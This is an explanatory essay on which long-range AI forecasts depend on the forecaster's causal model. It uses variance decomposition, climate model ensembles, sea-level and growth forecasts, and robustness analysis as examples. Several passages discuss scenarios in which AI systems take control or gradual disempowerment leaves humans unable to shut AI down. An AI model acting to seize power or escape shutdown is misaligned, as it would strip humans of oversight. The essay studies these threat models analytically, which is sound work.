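# Which long-range AI forecasts depend on the choice of causal model

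## What it means for a forecast to depend on its causal model

Long-range AI forecasts are estimates of how artificial intelligence will have affected work, wealth, war and political power several decades from now. Economists, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters make them, and their answers differ widely. Weather forecasters can check a method against thousands of past days, but there is no record of past civilisations that built machines able to do most human thinking. Anyone forecasting AI's distant effects therefore has to rely on a causal model, an account of what causes what. Two people who accept the same facts can hold different causal models, and their forecasts may then differ.

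Whether different causal models give different forecasts depends on the question. Someone who expects governments to keep firm control of AI and someone who expects AI systems to take power can both say that, in 2100, machines will "very probably" do most of the cognitive work that people now get paid for. But they disagree sharply about whether humans will still decide what happens then, and more careful arithmetic within either model will not resolve that disagreement.

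### Models, parameters and scenarios

Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom ceiling in October, and the owner wants to know how large it will be in March. The owner first thinks that rain is coming in through a cracked tile. This is a causal model, an account in equations or words of which factors produce an outcome and how. Besides informing the guess about March, a causal model also has implications for interventions and for what would have happened had things been different, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. The tile model implies that a new tile will stop the patch growing, and that there would have been no patch if the tile had been sound.

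A mechanism is one causal process inside such a model, such as water running down a rafter into the plaster. Glennan (1996) defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes this as arguably the first definition. In AI forecasting, one much-discussed mechanism is AI systems speeding up AI research.

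Suppose a homeowner blames a damp patch on the ceiling on rain coming through a cracked roof tile, but does not know how much water gets in for each centimetre of rain. This is parameter uncertainty, because the owner takes the causal model as given and is unsure only of a quantity in it. Measuring the leak over a few rainy days would reduce that uncertainty. But the water may instead come from a dripping pipe in the loft, or from bathroom steam condensing on a cold spot. Not knowing which of these explanations is right is structural uncertainty. If the pipe is the cause, even an exact measurement of the tile's leak rate would not correct the owner's explanation.

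Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the structure and θ the parameters that have meaning only within it. Draper objects that statisticians routinely admit uncertainty about θ but use the data to pick the S that looks best, then treat it as known to be true. This usually makes the range of forecasts too narrow. The simplest case of structural uncertainty, which appears in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), is not knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. For example, firms that use a lot of AI might grow faster because of it, or fast-growing firms might have more money to buy it. Both explanations fit the same correlation, but they give different forecasts of what happens when a slow-growing firm buys AI.

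The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about the main driving forces. It distinguishes scenarios from both predictions and forecasts. "A very wet winter" is a scenario for the ceiling. "If the winter is very wet, the patch will double" is a conditional forecast, and it still needs a causal model, since under the pipe model the patch would be the same after a wet winter as after a dry one. Climate scientists don't assign probabilities to their emissions scenarios, but Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that this does not make the scenarios equally likely.

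In practice these categories overlap. Lehner and colleagues note that climate models from different research centres differ in both parameters and structure, and that nobody can fully separate the two in the existing collection of models. Emissions are easy to treat as a scenario because they enter a climate model from outside the physics. In AI forecasting, whether something counts as a scenario can depend on the model. A treaty that halts AI development might be a scenario for an economist, who takes it as given, and an output for a political scientist who models when governments sign treaties.

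The ceiling will need repainting in the spring whether the cause is tile, pipe or steam, so "will it need repainting?" is a model-robust question, meaning its answer changes little across the plausible models. "Will a new tile fix it?" is model-sensitive because the answer depends on which of the three is the cause.

### Who could be in control in 2100

The question about control needs to be made more precise before anyone can forecast the answer, because "decide" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a family can control its own budget in a country whose government controls very little. The definition is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, which, the paper observes,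 has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives. The paper still gives an example of humanity exercising control. People noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

Possible futures fall into three kinds, depending on whether any agent or coordinated group can steer the whole and, if so, whether humans or AIs do. In a competitive evolutionary future, nobody can, and the main course depends on which agents and practices survive competition. In a human-controlled future, the decisions of humans or their institutions set the main course, while in an AI-controlled future, those of one AI system or a coordinated group of AI systems do. Serious arguments support each of the three.

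Humanity could pass the steering test without a world dictator. In *The Choice Transition*, an essay on what shapes history over the very long run, deliberate steering means acting on large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how new social forces will interact. Many people with conflicting preferences could do this, provided they could see a harmful new force coming and agree to block it. One of the essay's examples is a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate. Humanity could also pass the test while competition continues. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one where, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Firms competing for customers under rules that somebody deliberately set up do not make a future evolutionary in this sense.

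Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. No one had chosen this outcome, and no one with Stone Age technology could have. Humanity has more control over its future today, but *The Choice Transition* argues that it is still far from able to steer. Asking whether humans will "still" decide what happens therefore assumes a degree of control that they may not have now.

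The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, so two forecasters could expect exactly the same events and classify them differently. The most awkward case is an economy in which AIs make nearly all the decisions while competing with one another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any AI plotting for power. In their account, firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that drop it, income stops flowing to workers, and AI systems take over choices about investment, hiring and suppliers. (*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of this account.) Humans have lost control in such a world but, as Chin and colleagues argue, no AI need have gained it. By the steering test, this is a competitive evolutionary future. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a very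 similar world, with people as "passengers in an autonomous economy that eludes human management", as one in which AIs have effective control.

The line between human and AI control is also unclear. Assadi counts humanity as choosing its future if some group of humans once set the goals of very capable AIs that then make the important decisions and enforce the laws indefinitely. People alive in 2100 might have no say in such a world. A forecaster will call it human-controlled if they go by who set the goals, but not if they go by who makes the decisions. *The Choice Transition* also raises the possibility of blended agents, such as a government that uses AI to plan and people to judge.

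The date a forecast is about also matters. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), humans influence the evolution of AI as long as they decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy, and "decoupling" is the end of that control. If decoupling happens in 2090, humans have control for most of the century but lose it near the end.

### Measuring the dependence

A forecaster who cannot tell which model is right can give each a weight and average the answers. If model i has weight wᵢ and gives probability pᵢ to a "yes", and the weights add up to 1, the overall forecast is p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty around that forecast into two parts. In words, the total variance equals the average variance within the models plus the variance between the models' own averages. In symbols, with Y for the outcome and M for the model:

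Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

For a yes/no question, let Y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the law becomes:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²

Dividing the last term by the total on the left gives the share of the variance that comes from not knowing which model is right. This kind of calculation is called a variance decomposition.

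Here is an invented example. Its numbers are there to show the arithmetic and are not evidence about 2100.

| Causal model (invented) | Weight | Machines do most cognitive work | Humans still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human institutions hold | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AIs take control | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Competition decides | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.93 | 0.3625 |

The entries in the last column fall between 0 and 1 because a model describes the forces at work but does not guarantee the outcome. Institutions can be as strong as they are in the first model and still lose.

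For the question about work, the total variance is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651. The part between models is 0.40 × 0.03² + 0.60 × 0.02² = 0.0006, or about 1% of the total. For the question about control, the total is 0.3625 × 0.6375, about 0.231, and the part between models is about 0.128, or 55%. Learning which model was right would therefore remove, on average, about 1% of the variance for the question about work and more than half for the question about control.

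If the forecaster changes the weights on the three models to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the forecast about work barely moves, from 0.93 to 0.945, but the forecast about control drops from 0.3625 to 0.14. The between-model share for control also drops, to about 41%, because most of the weight is now on two models with similar answers. This happens even though the three models' answers are as far apart as before. A forecaster can therefore make a question look less model-sensitive just by becoming more confident.

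The measure also understates disagreement between models about rare events such as catastrophes. Suppose two equally weighted models give a disaster probabilities of 0.1% and 1.9%. The second probability is nineteen times the first, yet the difference between them accounts for less than 1% of the variance, because nearly all the variance for a rare event comes from uncertainty about whether it will happen, whichever model is used. Reports should therefore give each model's probability alongside the percentage.

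Draper applied the law to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986. Investigators traced the explosion to a joint sealed with rubber O-rings. The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights on record had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six structures relating seal damage to temperature and, in some, to test pressure. Five of them gave almost identical results over the range in which shuttles had flown, but at 31°F their average probabilities of damage to a seal ran from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth gave temperature no effect, and the data left it with a weight of half a percent. Differences between structures made up about 30% of the variance in the estimated probability of damage. Allowing for this structural uncertainty only strengthened the case that the risk was unacceptable. A forecast for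 2100 extrapolates much further, so a good fit to the record so far is little help in choosing which model to trust for that date.

### Robust across which models?

A model-robust answer is robust only across the models included in the comparison. For example, we could add a fourth model to the invented example, one in which a war or a lasting ban stops AI development and the probability that machines do most cognitive work is only 0.10. If we give it a weight of 0.15 and shrink the other three weights in proportion, the average for that question falls from 0.93 to about 0.81. The share of variance between models rises from 1% to 56%, even though the original three models' answers are as close to one another as before.

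No forecaster can avoid this by including every possible model. Draper shows that with only ten yes/no observations, the space of possible models has more than a thousand dimensions, so any analysis has to give most models zero weight. Forecasters usually compare the models that are already available. Lehner and colleagues describe the climate models as an "ensemble of opportunity" rather than a statistical distribution. Whether agreement among such models is a reason to believe the result is a separate question, but such agreement has misled people before.

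In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios. Their report concluded that most of the uncertainty about oil prices was about how fast they would rise, not whether they would. In the scenario the group treated as its plausible middle case, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, but the actual price was about $13.

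Draper later reworked the exercise, weighting all twelve scenarios and allowing for prediction error within each model. Scenarios and models each accounted for about 40% of the variance, and prediction error for the remaining 20%. The resulting range was far wider, and Draper argues that decision-makers who had seen it would have hedged more. The lowest of the twelve scenario averages was $29. The true price, about $14, would still have surprised decision-makers who had seen the wider distribution, because it fell just below the first percentile.

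A question can also look robust because it is so vague that a yes rules out almost nothing. Machines already do nearly all the world's arithmetic, so if "cognitive work" means the number of calculations performed, almost any model predicts that machines will do most of it in 2100, as they have for decades. Similarly, the answer to "Will humans have some influence in 2100?" is yes under every model in which humans survive and can still affect anything.

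Loose wording can also make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Two people forecasting "human-level AI" could give dates 69 years apart without disagreeing, if each meant a different one of these milestones. The paper also finds that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definitions and has the same information. Differences between causal models may be a cause of this remaining disagreement.

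A sharper version of the question about control might be whether, in 2100, some human government or coalition could order a widely used class of AI systems shut down and have the order carried out. The answer is probably yes if human institutions hold, but probably no in the AI-run economy that nobody steers, even if the people there are rich and no machine has ever acted against them.

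## What model comparisons in climate science and economics found

Climate scientists have real forecasts to decompose. In 2009 Hawkins and Sutton published a variance decomposition for temperature, using 15 climate models run under three emissions scenarios. The runs disagreed partly because simulated weather is chaotic, so two runs of the same model have their warm and cool decades at different times. This is internal variability. Models also warm by different amounts in response to the same greenhouse gases, which climate scientists call model uncertainty. And the scenarios assume different emissions. Hawkins and Sutton wrote each source as a variance, for a date t and a place l, and added them up:

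T(t, l) = M(t, l) + I(t, l) + S(t, l)

T is the total, M the variance between models, I the internal variability and S the variance between scenarios. The sum is like the one in the invented example about 2100, except that it has a separate term for scenarios.

To estimate the terms, Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each run. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the deviations from it as internal variability. M is the variance across the models' curves, I is the average variance of the deviations, and S is the variance across scenarios after averaging over the models.

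The sum omits the interaction between models and scenarios. Two models might nearly agree under low emissions but differ by two degrees under high emissions, so the gap between them depends on both the models and the scenario. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011) added a term for this interaction in *A simple, coherent framework for partitioning uncertainty in climate predictions*. Their results for global temperature largely agreed with earlier ones.

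The fitted curve is a bigger problem. If the oceans in one run happen to warm and cool slowly over several decades, the curve follows those swings, and the method wrongly counts them as a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues could check how much this matters because research centres had by then run each of seven models between 16 and 100 times, from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging that many runs of a model cancels most of the chance swings and leaves the model's response to emissions.

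They also tested the older method on a case with a known answer, fitting the curves to runs of a single model as if each run came from a different model. True model uncertainty was zero, so any the method found was error. For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10% of total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For temperature in the British Isles, it peaked at between 10% and 50%, depending on the model. The older method is therefore good enough for global averages but can be very inaccurate for a small region.

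### How the largest source changes with the date and the quantity

Internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty in the first years of a global mean temperature forecast. Differences between models then become the largest source, followed from about the middle of the century by the choice of emissions scenario. For winter precipitation near Seattle, however, internal variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century, so neither a perfect climate model nor a known emissions path would make the forecast much more certain.

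Lehner and colleagues studied uncertainty about global precipitation using two archives of runs that research centres had made to a common plan, CMIP5 (28 models) and the newer CMIP6 (21 models at the time). In CMIP6, differences between models are the largest source of this uncertainty throughout the century, and they still contribute more than 60% of it in the last decade. In CMIP5, they contribute about 45% in that decade.

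The two archives disagree about temperature too. These are the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe, with internal variability making up the rest:

| Source | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, CMIP5 | 26% | 24% |
| Scenarios, CMIP5 | 65% | 74% |
| Models, CMIP6 | 65% | 45% |
| Scenarios, CMIP6 | 26% | 54% |

For the middle of the century the shares are reversed. This is partly because the CMIP5 scenarios split from one another after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the newer ones have had less time to diverge. But CMIP6 also includes models that warm more strongly than any in CMIP5. Someone who had concluded from CMIP5 that the choice of model hardly mattered for 2050 would have had to revise that conclusion a few years later, after considerable scientific progress.

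Observations can reduce some of this disagreement. Hawkins and Sutton had proposed weighting each model by how well it reproduces recent warming:

w = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

Here x_obs is the observed warming trend and x_m is the model's trend. A model that matches the record exactly gets a weight of 1/x_obs, and one that warmed twice as fast gets half that. Lehner and colleagues applied the rule to trends from 1981 to 2014. Across the CMIP6 models, these trends have a correlation of 0.79 with the trends from 1981 to 2100 under very high emissions, so the observed trend can help constrain the long-range forecast. The weighting reduced model uncertainty in both archives, more so in CMIP6, and brought their temperature projections closer together.

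Lehner and colleagues also plotted precipitation against the amount of global warming instead of against the year. The two archives then showed almost the same uncertainty, so the additional disagreement about rain in CMIP6 had come from disagreement about temperature. Temperature in the British Isles, however, remained somewhat more uncertain in CMIP6 even at a given level of global warming.

### Parameters against structure in climate economics

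Integrated assessment models combine a simplified climate model with a model of the economy, so they can estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2015) compared six of these models to find out whether the uncertainty in their forecasts to 2100 came mainly from their parameters or their structures.

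They chose three parameters that every model contains in some form. These were population growth, productivity growth (how fast the output from a given amount of labour and capital rises) and climate sensitivity (how much a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet). Running a large model many thousands of times would have taken too long. Instead, each modelling team started from its own central values, moved each parameter to five settings, and ran all 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple equation to each model's results:

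Y_m ≈ R_m(u₁, u₂, u₃)

Y_m is an output of model m, such as temperature in 2100, the u's are the three parameters, and R_m contains linear terms, squared terms and products of pairs. This response surface approximates the full model and takes almost no time to compute. They drew random parameter values from the same probability distributions for all six models and used each surface to calculate the resulting outputs. The spread within one model's results comes from the three parameters, while the gaps between the models' results come from everything else that differs between them.

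For most of the variables studied, parameter uncertainty mattered more than differences between models. If that held generally, forecasters could pick one respectable model and concentrate on measuring its inputs. An earlier US government study had shown that a single input can have a large effect. It gave three models a common distribution for climate sensitivity alone, and its social cost of carbon for 2015 was $38 a ton at the median estimate and $109 at the 95th percentile.

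There are two reasons to read the finding narrowly. First, productivity growth compounds, so an economy that grows at 1% a year for 85 years ends up 2.3 times as large, while one that grows at 3% ends up 12 times as large. Any model that takes the growth rate as an input will therefore turn a modest range of rates into an enormous range of outputs, and differences in how the model treats the carbon cycle can hardly have as large an effect. Second, the growth rate counts as a parameter only because these models don't explain it. In a model where research spending drives productivity, some of the same uncertainty would count as structural, but the overall uncertainty about 2100 would be unchanged.

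Gillingham and colleagues write that they study model structure only "to a limited extent" and do not treat it formally. They list the possibility that a model contains a wrong theory as a separate kind of uncertainty. Agreement among the six models would not rule out a wrong theory, because all six could share it.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, say earlier comparisons of this kind covered a limited number of models with similar structures. They instead collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 published studies. For each estimate, they recorded the discount rate (how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today), the model's structure and which parameters the researchers had varied. A minority of very high estimates raised the mean to $132 a ton, while the median was $39.

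They then decomposed the variance in the logarithm of these estimates, after removing each study's average. Discounting accounted for the largest share of the explained variance, at 25%. Model identity and the treatment of model uncertainty together accounted for 24%, the persistence of climate damage 13%, and the representation of the Earth system 7%. Discounting and damage parameters together made up only 35%, and most of the rest was structural.

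The 13% for persistent damage is the best example of a causal disagreement. Suppose a hot year reduces an economy's output by 1%. In older models, the economy returns to its previous path once the heat passes. In models with persistent damage, the loss slows growth, so the next year starts from a lower level. After fifty such years, output is 1% lower than it would have been without the heat in the older models, and about 40% lower in the models with persistent damage. A few decades of data from a slowly warming world do not rule out either view.

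But some of what Moore and colleagues count as structure has nothing to do with causes. The addition that raised estimates most was distributional weighting, which counts a dollar lost by a poor person as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. It more than doubled estimates on average. Economists who agree on every consequence of a ton of carbon dioxide can still disagree about whether to weight losses this way.

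The shares also depend on which structures researchers have tried, so a mechanism can look unimportant in a decomposition because hardly anyone has modelled it. If including a mechanism adds a fixed amount d to the logarithm of an estimate, and a fraction p of estimates include it, the variance it produces is p(1 − p)d². Tipping points in the climate system appear in about 2% of the literature, and their share of the variance rounds to zero. When Moore and colleagues surveyed the researchers who had produced the estimates, the answers implied an average probability between 0.58 and 0.69 that each of nine structural additions belonged in a model. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.6 makes the variance about twelve times as large for the same d.

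Reweighting the literature to match the survey raised the mean from $132 to $283 a ton, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. The new figure calls for some caution because only 68 of 176 researchers responded, and people who have published an improvement to a model may overrate improvements. A different statistical method applied to the same evidence gave a mean of $633. The effect of model structure seems more reliable than any of these totals. With everything else held fixed, making all nine additions instead of none roughly doubled the mean estimate, from $186 to $367.

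The two studies are largely compatible. Gillingham and colleagues varied three influential parameters across six models with similar structures. Moore and colleagues examined a literature in which researchers had deliberately changed model structures, and they focused on the output that depends most on disputed damages and values.

### One mechanism and the height of the sea

Sea level is the clearest case of long-range forecasts differing because of a single mechanism. Floating ice shelves fringe the Antarctic ice sheet. If a shelf broke up quickly, it could expose an ice cliff tall enough to collapse under its own weight, which would leave another tall cliff behind it, and so on inland. This is the marine ice-cliff instability hypothesis. Nobody has directly observed the runaway process.

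Projections of sea-level rise by 2050 differ little between emissions scenarios. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09*, the sea-level chapter of its Sixth Assessment Report, projects a rise of 0.18 metres above the 1995–2014 level under very low emissions and 0.23 metres under very high emissions. Both figures leave out processes that scientists understand poorly.

By 2100, sea level projections start to depend on how the ice is assumed to behave, and for Antarctica's contribution this matters more than emissions. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that the IPCC projects a rise of 0.68 metres (likely range 0.55–0.90) under fairly high emissions, again without the poorly understood ice processes. Antarctica contributes a median of 0.11 metres of that, and the same amount under low emissions. With very high emissions and the poorly understood processes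 included, the 83rd percentile is 1.61 metres, of which Antarctica contributes 0.56.

After 2100, the sea-level forecasts diverge widely. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* notes that most models give a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2200, even under very high emissions. One model, which includes cliff collapse and assumes strong ocean warming, gives about 5 metres. For 2300, the IPCC's synthesis report gives a likely range of 1.7 to 6.8 metres above the 1900 level under very high emissions, but its storyline with ice-sheet instability exceeds 15 metres.

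Comparisons between different models mix the mechanism with everything else that differs between them. *The influence of realistic 3D mantle viscosity on Antarctica’s contribution* avoids this by running the same ice model with and without cliff collapse (and the meltwater fracturing that sets it off). It gives West Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2500:

| Emissions path | Without cliff collapse | With cliff collapse |
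|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 m | 1.68 m |
| Middle | 1.03 m | 2.15 m |
| High | 3.05 m | 5.75 m |

If we weight the six figures equally for illustration, emissions account for 72% of the variance, the mechanism for 23% and their interaction for 5%. If a coastal planner is sure that the world will avoid the high-emissions path and removes that row, the mechanism accounts for 87% and emissions for 13%, even though the ice model is the same.

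The case for fast collapse has weakened since researchers first modelled it. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, note that every projection including it had come from one ice-sheet model with a simple rule. Under that rule, cliffs began to fail at 80 metres above the water and retreated by up to 10 metres a day once they passed 100 metres. Early projections with this rule showed Antarctica adding up to 1 metre to sea level by 2100 and over 15 metres by 2300 under very high emissions. The same research group later lowered these figures to about 0.35 metres and 9 metres.

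Morlighem and colleagues used a newer rule, taken from detailed simulations of how ice deforms and breaks. Under this rule, ice cliffs up to 135 metres high are stable, but above that height the rate of collapse rises steeply. They put the rule into three ice-sheet models and instantly removed the whole floating shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier, a large West Antarctic glacier. In all three models, the ice front stayed near its starting position for the next hundred years. Removing the shelf made the glacier flow up to twice as fast, so new ice reached the front about as quickly as the cliff lost it. The faster flow also stretched and thinned the ice behind the front, which lowered the cliff.

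They then forced the glacier to retreat for fifty years into a deeper basin, where the cliffs would be taller, and removed the shelf again. The retreat began but soon stopped. The cliffs would have had to break up 25 times faster to set off a runaway retreat.

This is good evidence against a runaway at Thwaites this century, and it is stronger because it comes from three models. But all three used the same rule for cliff failure, and the researchers who derived that rule think it probably understates how fast cliffs collapse. The experiments also do not rule out a slower instability, in which the ice retreats over centuries into ever deeper ground.

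Some long-term questions about the Antarctic ice sheet depend less on the choice of model than questions about the next century do. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties* combined two ice-sheet models and varied their parameters widely. By 2300, Antarctica's contribution to sea level ranged from −0.09 to 1.74 metres under low emissions and from 0.73 to 5.95 metres under very high emissions. But under very high emissions, large-scale retreat began at every parameter setting. A forecaster could therefore be confident that such emissions would lead to large-scale ice loss, but have little idea how much ice would be gone by 2200.

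### Growth to 2100 from statistics and from experts

Forecasts of economic growth need no climate model and have more than a century of records behind them. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Their model splits the logarithm of each country's income into two parts:

y = f + c

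The global factor f moves every country together, and c is each country's position relative to it. Poor countries tend to catch up, but slowly, and some would take centuries to close half of the gap. The model gives average world growth of 2.0% per person per year over the next hundred years, with a two-thirds chance of a rate between 1.1% and 3.0%. After a century, people would be three times as rich at the lower rate and nineteen times as rich at the higher rate.

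Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed economists instead. The median forecast for 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a two-thirds chance that the rate will be between 1.0% and 3.2%, which is nearly the same as the statistical model's result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the economists have seen the same history that the model uses.

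Model structure still matters a great deal within the statistical approach. Müller and colleagues also forecast each country from its own record alone, which removes any tendency to converge on the rest of the world. In the median forecast, South Korea is then more than six times as rich as the United States after a hundred years, because its past rapid growth continues. South Korea's own figures don't rule this out, and the forecast looks absurd only in light of a theory about why poor countries grow fast and rich ones don't.

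The record also provides almost no evidence about one of the most important quantities, how much the underlying growth rate drifts from one generation to the next. Müller and colleagues found that their data hardly changed their starting assumption about this drift. When they assumed more drift, the median forecast fell and the range widened. They also tested the model by forecasting the decades after 1977 using only the data available by then. It was too optimistic about individual countries, and about half of them ended up in the bottom quarter of their forecast range. The same test from 1987 and from 1997 went reasonably well.

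Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) compared expert and statistical forecasts in *The Social Cost of Carbon*. They interviewed ten economists about growth in the rich countries of the OECD up to 2300, and scored each one on eleven questions with known answers. At every date, the economists' combined forecast was lower than the statistical model's and had a narrower range. The economists thought sustained growth above 4% a year was very unlikely. But expert judgement does not always narrow a forecast. In the same project, nine demographers reviewed a statistical projection of world population and decided that its range for birth rates in 2300 was too narrow.

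The narrow range for growth is partly due to what Rennert and colleagues removed. They dropped one economist's answers that allowed for events that end civilisation, because such events were outside the survey's scope and stretched the combined forecast towards extreme values. They also cut the most extreme paths from the statistical model, on the grounds that no country had ever grown or shrunk so fast for so long. These choices are defensible for pricing carbon, where US federal policy assumes that civilisation continues. But applying the resulting range to a world with advanced AI would rule out both explosive growth and economic collapse from the start, which are the outcomes that people who forecast AI's effects argue about.

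### What carries over to AI

The rainfall result suggests how AI forecasters could find out what they disagree about. Two people who give very different figures for unemployment in 2060 could each say how much unemployment they would expect once machines can do half of today's jobs. If their answers match, they disagree about when machines will reach that point rather than about labour markets. Where someone has written down a model, forecasters can also copy the ice-sheet experiment by running the model with and without AI speeding up AI research, keeping everything else the same.

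Such comparisons are difficult for AI because most causal models of its distant effects are arguments in words. Climate scientists can run twenty models on the same emissions and compare the temperatures they predict. Gillingham and colleagues could vary the same three parameters in six models because all six had them. An argument that competition will push firms to drop human oversight and an argument that a single AI system will seize power have no equations in common. They have no shared parameter to vary, and often no shared output except the final yes or no.

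Experts who give similar reasons can also give very different numbers. Rennert and colleagues asked ten other experts about future carbon dioxide emissions. Their reasons were often similar, but for the same path of economic growth, their median forecasts for 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tons a year. Sorting AI forecasters by the story they tell would leave similar gaps within each group, so the share of variance "between models" in a survey would depend on how finely the forecasters were sorted.

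Lehner and colleagues could compare climate models with three decades of measured warming, and Müller and colleagues could test their forecasts on 113 countries. AI forecasters have no such record. The closest parallel among these cases is marine ice-cliff instability, because nobody has observed that runaway process either, and for years the alarming projections came from a single model. But glaciologists could still simulate how ice breaks and measure the bed under Thwaites Glacier. Studying today's AI systems may similarly settle some steps in an argument about 2100, but it won't show how governments, firms and much more capable machines will affect one another over seventy years.

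Before any of the newer experiments on the collapse of ice cliffs existed, the IPCC left the process out of its likely range for sea-level rise because confidence in the projections was low. It drew the process as a separate dashed line on the same chart, which shows how high the water might rise if the mechanism is real, without assigning it a probability. A chart of AI forecasts could include a similar line for each mechanism that forecasters can describe but cannot yet test.

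## When agreement between models is a reason for belief

The three ice-sheet models in which Thwaites Glacier stayed in place all used the same rule for when a cliff fails. Their agreement is some evidence that the result does not depend on how each model represents ice flow, but it is not evidence that the rule is right. Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for the search for results that many models share, and they have argued since the 1960s about whether it gives a reason to believe those results.

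Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that agreement between models can be a reason to believe a result. Every model of a natural population contains false simplifications, so a biologist who derives a result from one model cannot tell whether it comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins proposed deriving the result again from models that keep the same biological assumption but simplify differently, an approach he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one of the simplifications.

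Levins tried this on the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He got this result from a model with two distinct habitats and from another with a continuous range of them. In both, however, he left out genetics and calculated which population would be best suited to the environment. He therefore added a model with a single gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

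Two models implied a second claim, that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, but their agreement was weak evidence for it. In both models, a high breeding rate also made a population crash faster once it outgrew its food, which nobody had intended. In the simpler model, adding a term for deaths from predators could reverse the result.

### What a robust result applies to

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through a better-known case. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average numbers of predators (P) and prey (V) are:

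P = r/a and V = m/(ab)

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. The average number of predators therefore falls and the average number of prey rises, so a farmer who sprays an insect pest may end up with more of it.

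The same model predicts that both populations will rise and fall in endless regular cycles. Those cycles disappear if the model includes a limit on how many prey the land can support, but the pesticide still favours the prey. It also favours the prey in a model where there is a limit on how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg states the robust result as a conditional. If prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey. Agreement between models supports the whole conditional, but only evidence about the predators and prey in a particular field can show that the "if" clause is true there. Similarly, even if a forecaster showed that firms drop human oversight in every plausible model of fierce competition, they would still need evidence that real firms will face competition that fierce.

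### When every model is false

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. As Weisberg sets out their argument, agreement guarantees a true result only if the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, because false models can all agree on a false result. But modellers turn to robustness analysis because all their models are simplified, and so false.

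The condition is less demanding if at least one model only has to be adequate, meaning good enough to get this particular answer right. A map with badly drawn coastlines can still correctly show that Norway is north of Italy. But we still need a reason to think that one of the models is adequate, and agreement alone does not provide one. Levins replied that robustness analysis does not compete with observation, because biologists use observation both to choose the assumption their models share and to test the models' predictions.

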